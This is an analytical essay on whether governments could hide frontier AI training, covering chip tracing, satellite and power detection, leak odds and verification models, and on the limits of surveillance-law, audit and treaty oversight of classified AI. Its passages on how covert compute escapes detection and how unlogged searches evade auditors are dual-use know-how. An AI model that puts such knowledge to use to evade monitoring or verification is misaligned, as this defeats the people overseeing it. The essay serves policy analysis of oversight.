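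Herrera would be unlikely to tell a journalist about a secret model, so his denial is weak evidence. His reasons are better evidence because outsiders can check them. His argument about money is strong for a series of models but weaker for a single training run. His argument about privacy applies to NSA but not to every agency, as Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian calls shows.

His description of his own job supports the same conclusion. He told The Record that the research directorate acts as the agency's eyes and ears in academia and industry and helps to prevent technological surprise, which suggests that it expects many breakthroughs to happen elsewhere. NSA's *The Cutting Edge of Classified* (2024) calls the directorate the largest in-house research group in US intelligence. Some of its published work applies existing kinds of model. For example, NSA (2025) describes in its journal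 a project with the Georgia Tech Research Institute that used language models to forecast cyber threats.

A state still has reason to want its own laboratory, because its agencies hold data that no company has. *Interview with the Head of the NSA's Research Directorate* (Schneier, 2022) quotes an article that describes this data as vast, unclear, often stolen, and in hundreds of languages and technical formats. But this is mainly a reason to adapt an existing model. General knowledge and reasoning come mostly from public text, and an agency can add its own material afterwards at a small fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch.

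Surprise is a stronger motive. If an agency had a model that could find weaknesses in ciphers or software that no public model could find, its targets would not know to fix them. A government that suspects a rival of secretly building such a model also has a reason to build one, even if the suspicion is wrong. And a government with its own model doesn't depend on a company that might refuse a task or switch off the service.

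A secret laboratory would struggle to hire leading AI researchers. US federal salaries mostly stop at around $200,000, far below what AI companies pay them, and a security clearance generally requires citizenship, which rules out many. Contractors can pay more, but people who accept secret work still give up publishing and much of the contact with outside colleagues that keeps them up to date. Israel's Unit 8200 solved the problem only when a war brought it reservists from Google, Meta and Microsoft.

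A government could solve this problem by taking over part of the industry. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examined how the government might own, fund and protect such a project. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they warned that cheap attacks could disable today's top AI data centres for months and that spies could steal the models. If so, China might find out about a large project even if it stayed hidden from the American public.

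Secrecy also conflicts with safety. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-led project report upwards at regular intervals, whenever its computing passes set thresholds, and whenever it detects worrying abilities. It also recommends formal channels for dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers. A government trying to keep the project's existence secret would find these measures awkward, because each gives more people the knowledge to expose it.

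None of these proposals describes an existing hidden laboratory. But an openly funded project could become a secret laboratory in the sense used here if the government classified its results.

### Following the chips

Anyone looking for a hidden training run would probably start with the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers can't do without it.

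Hidden chips are easier to trace because few companies supply them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is still about seven times the 145,000 chips in the example.

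Smuggling accounts for part of the gap. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The run would need less than a quarter of the central estimate. But smuggled chips go to whoever pays for them, and a laboratory would have to gather tens of thousands in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections between them.

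US officials have secretly tracked shipments of AI chips to see whether they ended up in China, according to Fortune (2025). Part of their concern is that such chips could serve military intelligence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export rules, warns.

Tracing chips works much less well for finding an American programme. The NSA doesn't have to smuggle them, and if it rents its computing from Amazon, tracing the chips would correctly lead to Amazon but wouldn't show who uses them. The 203-megawatt run would take up about 16% of the expansion Amazon announced for government customers.

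### Power, heat and pictures from space

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is hard to hide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains how Epoch's team estimates a site's power from satellite pictures. The team identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and their fans, and uses a model to convert these details into megawatts. Construction permits and company announcements provide the remaining information, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using the pictures to check what companies choose to publish.

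Detection gets harder as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites by their equivalent in H100s, at roughly a kilowatt each.

| Chips | Power | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building, which is unusual |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the computers fit in a 12-metre container |

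Of the projects above, a new frontier model and the 10% project exceed 10 megawatts, while the 1% project falls well below. The evidence for this threshold is thin, because it comes from a single open study, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better with their own satellites, or worse against a government that is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that no one can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

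Electricity records could help identify a secret AI laboratory if the utility cooperates. Unlike an office, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But many factories do too, as do cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2025), rates ordinary and infrared satellite images as ready to use within a year and lists existing methods for detecting underground construction. But it warns that a satellite probably can't tell an AI data centre from any other kind. This is the main weakness for a US laboratory, because outsiders already know where the Utah site is but not what its computers are doing.

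Teague and his co-authors considered whether a state might hide the computers on the seabed and thought it unlikely. Seawater would cool the chips well and make the heat hard to detect from above, but building the site would involve shipyards and cable-laying vessels that others can watch. Repairs would be the worst problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 145,000 would stop about every 21 minutes. On land, handling so many faults requires technicians on site around the clock and regular deliveries of spare parts, both of which other people may notice.

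### People who leave and people who talk

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A secret AI laboratory might leave a similar gap if several well-known researchers left their companies without saying where they were going. This would be a weaker sign than the one Flyorov noticed, because AI companies already keep much of their best work unpublished.

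The Soviet Union also had informants inside the Manhattan Project. Whether a secret AI project would leak depends on how many people know about it, how long it lasts and how loyal they are. If each person has a chance p of revealing it in a given year, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(people × years)

If each of 1,000 people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, the chance of at least one leak in three years would be 95%. But that yearly rate is probably far too high for an intelligence agency. If a workforce of 35,000 produced three serious leakers in ten years, the yearly rate would be about 1 in 117,000 per person, and the same project would have only a 2.5% chance of a leak. The true chance might be well above 2.5%, because a laboratory full of recent hires from AI companies would be less used to secrecy, and a foreign intelligence service would be trying hard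 to recruit them.

AI may make a human source inside a laboratory more valuable but harder to meet. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but spread so much noise and disinformation that human sources will matter more. It also suggests that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where case officers will operate.

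### Published models of detection

Most research on hidden computing assumes that an international agreement limits AI and that governments are trying to catch one another cheating. That assumption affects how the results apply to 2026, when no such agreement was in force and other countries had no general right to inspect a US laboratory.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. The first is security features built into AI chips. Two more use separate devices, one to tap the data that chips exchange and the other to measure something physical, such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying by national intelligence agencies. Satellite images only supplement these layers. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

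The working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and is labelled as not yet formally peer reviewed. It considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would exclude much secret adaptation. It also predicts that cheats could get around the layers based on chips and devices until engineers make substantial progress. Monitoring devices can do little about chips that are never fitted with them. The layers based on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

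In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much AI computing a state could hide. In its "Plan A" scenario, the United States and China agree to move their AI chips into data centres that each can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that a Chinese effort that started diverting chips a year before the deal could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence.

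The same discussion puts the median at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, ten times what the example run needs. The figure is so large because the scenario has far more chips than exist today. The group argues that this would still be safe because everyone else would have vastly more, so the hidden project would fall behind. The estimate assumes a competent US government, and the 1.5 million figure does not include the chance that someone would discover the project later. The group admits substantial uncertainty and says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

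A hidden project might also spread its chips over many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that a combination of methods would make such a project "highly unlikely" to stay secret. MIRI campaigns for governments to sign an agreement halting advanced AI development, so it has a reason to be optimistic about enforcing one.

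Detection doesn't have to be certain to discourage cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft from 2026, borrows an idea from cryptography, that a cheat who wants to stay hidden will hold back when

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If the penalty for getting caught is five times the gain, a 30% chance of detection is enough to deter a government from cheating. But without a treaty, a government that builds a secret laboratory may not be cheating, and exposure could bring little more than brief bad publicity.

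### When weak signs add up

Suppose that investigators have five methods, such as chip records, electricity, satellite pictures, staff movements and informers, and that each has a 30% chance of revealing a given hidden project. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

In practice the methods would often fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that the laboratory sits inside an existing secret data centre, where the chips, power and guards all have an ordinary explanation. Suppose also that each method works only 5% of the time there and 55% of the time elsewhere, so the average is still 30%. The chance that at least one of the five methods works is then 23% if the laboratory is in such a data centre and 98% if it is not, which averages to 60%. Adding five more methods of the same quality raises this only to 70%, whereas ten independent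 methods would reach 97%.

Baker and colleagues' layers partly share this difficulty, because whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all depend on someone inside being willing to talk or bad at lying. A small, loyal team could defeat all three at once.

Signs that share a cause can also produce false alarms. Suppose one of the world's roughly 1,000 large data centres hides a secret training run. Five signs point to a particular site, and each is four times as likely if the run is there, which adds 6 decibans in Turing's terms. If the signs were independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 1,000, making it about as likely as not that the run is at that site. But if 20 of the 1,000 are government data centres without such a run that show all five signs anyway, the chance is only about 1 in 21. An investigator may therefore gain more from learning what ordinary secret sites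 look like than from finding a sixth sign.

Published estimates need the same care because they can share a source. Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of AI computing sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace. Their figure does not independently support the 98.5% in Astral Codex Ten, since both pieces are accounts of Plan A, and the Astral Codex Ten writer also contributed some text to the plan. If the AI Futures Project has made a mistake, both pieces repeat it.

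### Training, adapting and using

| Case | Resources | Who outside the agency would probably know | Best chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden frontier training run | Billions of dollars; 100 MW or more | Chip suppliers, a utility, builders, probably foreign spies | Construction and the chip supply |
| Secret adaptation of a known model | A few chips to many thousands; often below 10 MW | Perhaps the model's developer, perhaps nobody | A member of staff, or a company engineer on site |
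| Secret use | An account, or a copy of the model | The supplier, if it hosts the service | A leak, a lawsuit or a later disclosure |

A government could probably conceal the purpose of one large training run from the public for a while, especially inside a classified cloud. Concealing it from a determined rival for years, while keeping up with the companies, seems much less likely. Secretly adapting an existing model avoids most of the obstacles, because it needs fewer specialists, benefits directly from the agency's unusual data, and lets the agency start again each time a company releases a better model. According to MeriTalk, Herrera noted that making a large language model is expensive but that open models let anybody with a laptop do remarkable things.

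In 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a contractor for US intelligence agencies secretly used generative AI in Sable Spear, an operation against suppliers of the opioid fentanyl. The contractor's software found twice as many companies and 400% more people in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts had found alone. Officials publicised the results and even shared them with China, but did not mention that the firm had used generative AI to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases. An Associated Press article republished by Fortune (2024) revealed this about five years later.

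No satellite or chip registry would have revealed this. Rules about how an agency uses a model would therefore be harder to enforce than limits on training. Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI-enabled devices in areas such as weapons (*Verification for International AI Governance*). Intelligence work is at least as sensitive, because an inspector checking what an agency had asked its model would have to see whom the agency was spying on.

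## What laws, audits and treaties show about outside inspection

Some judges, legislators and inspectors have the clearances to examine secret AI work. How useful their access is depends on how much of the work they can see and whether they can stop any of it.

### Section 702 after its deadline

US agencies collect signals intelligence mainly under two legal authorities. If a suspect in Karachi uses an American email service, an agency can get the emails from the company under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The agency generally acts under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, when it intercepts the same person's radio calls abroad.

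Under Section 702, a special court reviews the government's surveillance procedures, but no judge approves individual targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the collected communications. The court can approve them for up to a year or order changes. The government then directs companies to hand over the targets' communications. Michigan Public (2026) reports that intelligence agencies target hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. They also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners.

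Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 to 198. Collection continued because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's last approval runs until 17 March 2027. During a similar gap in 2008, Yahoo refused to comply with a directive and the court ordered it to obey, according to the Brennan Center. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case companies began refusing to comply.

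Congress had not decided by 18 November whether to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes leading Democrats on the intelligence committees pressing for a vote before the new Congress sits. Senator Ron Wyden and others want the government to get a warrant before it searches the collection for an American's messages.

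If Congress does nothing, starting in March the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. But in June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Such an executive order could eliminate the yearly court review without replacing it.

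Executive Order 12333 already allows surveillance without court approval. NSA follows procedures that the attorney general approves, and it said in 2013 that it did most of its signals intelligence work under this order alone. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that a brief lapse of Section 702 would be "no big deal", partly because the government had other ways to collect foreign intelligence. President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of 2022 added limits on all signals intelligence, and Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* calls these limits self-imposed. The 2022 order also set up a panel that hears complaints from people in approved countries and can require an agency to delete data, though the panel never tells them whether anyone spied on them. A later president can revoke both the limits and the panel.

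Neither authority was written with language models in mind. NSA's detailed procedures, some of which are classified, largely determine whether it may train a model on intercepts.

### Searches that nobody counted

An analyst who searches the Section 702 collection for a particular American must follow special rules, which since 2024 have included written justifications and records. Congress made 56 changes to the law that year, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026). But the agencies' software also let an analyst run a broad search and then filter the results to one American's messages, and the system did not record this as a search for that American.

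On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court objected. The ruling is secret, so this account relies on press reports. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites a New York Times report that the court ordered the government to rebuild the filters because it considered narrowing the results in this way to be a search. The court nevertheless approved another year of collection. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed. By law the government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, but by 27 October it had published neither.

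Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, points out that auditors could not review unlogged searches. Such searches also make the official compliance figures hard to interpret. The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules in the year to April 2025. If, for example, agents logged 10,000 searches, of which 140 broke the rules, and ran another 2,000 unlogged searches through filters without the required approval, the compliance rate would be 82%, but auditors checking the log would still find 98.6%.

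The inspector general's office also found that the FBI's internal auditors were short of staff and about to be merged into another division, and it could not conclude that the bureau's problems were "entirely in the past".

Language models could make the same problem much worse. An analyst might ask a model what a foreign target's American friends think of a forthcoming election, without typing any American's name. The model would then choose which messages to read. Unless the software recorded every message the model retrieved, an auditor would see only one search about a foreigner. In November, more than two dozen advocacy groups warned more broadly that AI makes it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data, in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

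### The list that Trump withdrew

For about 19 months, US agencies had a published list of nine prohibited uses of AI. President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Its companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the list. Agencies could not track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning. They also had to keep a human involved in any presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

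Most of these bans were narrow. They applied only if an agency had the forbidden "intent or purpose", and several were further limited by the word "solely". An agency that tracked an activist because of both her speeches and her travel to Pakistan would not clearly have broken the first ban.

Using a system to label someone a suspected terrorist, which is close to what SKYNET did with couriers, remained legal. But that use counted as "high-impact" if the label could affect the person's liberty or safety. The agency then had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and guard against their trusting it too much. Where feasible, someone outside the development team also had to evaluate the system.

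That evaluator could be the agency's own chief AI officer. Agencies reported their high-impact systems to the president's national security adviser, while the public was due to get a yearly count of the exceptions they had granted. Outsiders couldn't sue to enforce the rules. The rules also exempted most research, unless it was meant to produce a particular application for the agency, so a secret laboratory training a general model could have argued that they did not yet apply to it.

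The list no longer applies. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 rescinded NSM-25 and "associated guidance", which must include the framework, since officials wrote it to carry out NSM-25. Agencies' internal rules based on the framework may survive until somebody updates them. Trump prohibited "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" with AI and made commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. He also gave officials 90 days to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems, but did not require them to publish it. NSA's director helps write the standard tests for such systems, which will also apply to the agency's own software.

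The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum does not replace the prohibited and high-impact lists. EPIC also notes that Trump referred to the privacy of American "citizens", although constitutional protections also cover many other residents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dismisses the Biden memorandum as a source of "ideological mandates". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, treats Trump's memorandum and the order he signed three days earlier as a turn towards caution.

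The most useful assessment of the memorandum is Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, who was NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, is fairly sympathetic to the memorandum but thinks it leaves open who decides what counts as unlawful surveillance. That is a large omission because the government often interprets surveillance law in secret.

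Under Biden's framework, an official could waive safeguards for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the prohibitions. The Department of Homeland Security's revised policy, which took effect in September 2026 and covers its intelligence offices, lets the department's chief AI officer waive the prohibitions too, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that waivers require no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date.

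### Auditors, an empty board and a lawsuit

The inspectors general of NSA and the Pentagon jointly evaluated how NSA was integrating AI. The full report is classified, so outsiders can't tell which systems the inspectors examined or how they tested them. Inspectors general can question staff, read secret files and report to Congress, but they can't order an agency to switch anything off, and a president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's Robert Storch, who had previously been NSA's inspector general.

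The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was meant to be more independent. Congress set it up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to review counterterrorism programmes, gave it access to classified material and let it publish its conclusions. The board needs three of its five members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving only one member. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. Without a quorum the board can't open new investigations in its own name.

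In April 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union sued NSA under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about its AI, including the inspectors' joint evaluation. Such a lawsuit can force an agency to search its files and justify what it withholds. But NSA has an unusually strong defence, because a 1959 law lets it withhold almost anything about its activities. Judges usually accept the agency's explanation of why a document must stay secret.

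### Britain's datasets

Britain has tried to regulate some of the data that agencies use to train models. Its intelligence services hold bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of information about people, most of whom are of no interest to the services. A service normally needs a warrant to keep and examine one. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it.

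The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The intelligence service considers, for example, whether people made the information public themselves, how widely known it is, and whether others already use it. The head of the service can then authorise the dataset without a minister's approval. A commissioner must still approve it, unless it falls into a category that a commissioner has approved within the past year.

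The agencies argued that the old procedure required them to seek ministerial warrants for material that any company or student could download. They wanted this material partly to train machine learning systems. Lord Anderson, a senior lawyer who reviewed the law in 2023, largely agreed and recommended the new category.

The argument is somewhat persuasive. In 2009 MI5 lacked recordings of Northern Irish speech for training its software, and a collection of public videos would have helped. Requiring a minister to sign a warrant for a library of news reports does little to protect privacy.

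Privacy groups objected that the use of public information can still invade people's privacy. One photograph from a demonstration reveals little, but a million photographs combined with face recognition could show who attends demonstrations. The groups also found the phrase "low" expectation of privacy too vague, and worried that it could cover social media posts and pictures of faces. The commissioners are only a partial safeguard, because they review whether the service's decision was reasonable rather than deciding afresh.

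The Act regulates keeping and examining a dataset, but a model trained on that dataset may retain parts of it after the service has deleted the original. Biden's framework at least required US departments to make rules for models trained on data later found to have been improperly obtained.

### Treaties that stop at national security

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed AI law in force, but Article 2(3) exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever runs them. A contractor's transcription software for a spy agency is therefore exempt, though the Act would cover it if the police used it to investigate fraud. A company that sells a general model in Europe still has duties concerning its public product, but those duties don't let a regulator see how an intelligence service uses its copy.

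The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and Israel signed on the first day. Article 3 says that a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A secret laboratory could probably rely on two of these exclusions.

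Courts can apply European human rights law to intelligence agencies, but only after the event. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. The judges reviewed the rules but did not inspect GCHQ's computers.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Both are limited to non-military matters, which would seem to exclude the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, but not GCHQ, which is a civilian body. The distinction hardly matters in practice, because the panel reviews research and has no right to enter a government site. Governments submit their views on military AI in separate UN discussions.

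The United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. These could prevent a misunderstanding if an AI agent from one country broke into a network in the other. But each government decides what to report, and neither gained a right to visit the other's laboratories. Their November 2024 understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons also did not include inspections.

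No international body has the right to inspect a state's classified AI work, though governments have accepted international inspections in other fields. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host may hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. No member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Hiding unrelated secrets would be harder at an intelligence agency, because an inspector would need to see what its staff had asked their AI models.

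### The double black box

*The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, describes two black boxes. The first is the secrecy around national security. Voters can't see inside it, so they rely on legislators, judges and government lawyers to check on their behalf. The second is the AI system, whose reasoning may be obscure even to its users. A legislator with the right clearance who asks why an agency put a man on a watch list may learn only that the software gave him a high score.

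The usual defence is that the public doesn't need to see secret work if cleared people can.

| Who may look | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court | Procedures and reported breaches under Section 702; nothing under Executive Order 12333 | Collection under Section 702 |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Secret briefings, budgets and documents that agencies supply | Funding; they can also propose laws |
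| Inspectors general | Their agency's files and staff | Nothing directly |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counterterrorism files, when it has a quorum | Nothing directly |
| British judicial commissioners | Applications for warrants and datasets | The warrant or dataset |
| Foreign governments and UN bodies | What the state chooses to show them | Nothing |

These powers are real, but a case from before modern AI shows how badly such oversight can go wrong. From 2006 the surveillance court let NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, provided that staff searched only for numbers they had good reason to link to terrorism. NSA also automatically compared new records each day with a list of numbers of interest. In early 2009 the government admitted that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or 11%, met the court's standard. NSA explained that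 no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

For months afterwards, the judge required NSA to seek the court's approval for searches. So the court could stop a programme once it knew the facts, but for nearly three years it had relied on a wrong description of this one. The public learned of this in September 2013, after Snowden's leaks and a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

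Britain had a similar failure, with a tribunal finding in 2023 that MI5 had for years broken the rules on storing and deleting data without properly telling the ministers and commissioners who approved its warrants. Their approval was a weak safeguard while they lacked such important information.

Secrecy can also stop legislators from speaking out about something they know is wrong. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew about the phone records but couldn't contradict him without revealing a secret.

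These failures mostly concern the first box. Deeks's second box may be easier to inspect than the name suggests, because an inspector can measure a model's mistakes without understanding every parameter. A statistician with access to SKYNET's data, for example, could have checked its false positive rate. Human analysts can't always explain their hunches either. But the inspector needs the data, a record of what the software did and enough skill to design the test, and a judge who receives only a written description has none of these.

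Deeks proposes that Congress pass a law for high-risk uses of AI in national security, modelled on the rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an operation and inform Congress. Such a law would make it harder for an agency to deploy a high-risk system without a senior official taking responsibility. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law and pay for independent evaluation. The House's renewal bill for Section 702 would instead require intelligence officials to conduct a monthly review of every FBI search for an American.

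Monthly reviews would have missed the hidden filter searches because the searches were not in the log. A warrant requirement would also have missed them unless the agencies accepted that using a filter was a search. Independent engineers with access to the software could have noticed that it displayed an American's messages without recording a search. Any reform that leaves out such engineers probably depends too much on agencies describing their own systems correctly.

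Even excellent domestic oversight would not reassure a rival government. China has no reason to trust a secret American court's assurance that the NSA isn't training a dangerous model, and the United States would be just as skeptical of a Chinese court.
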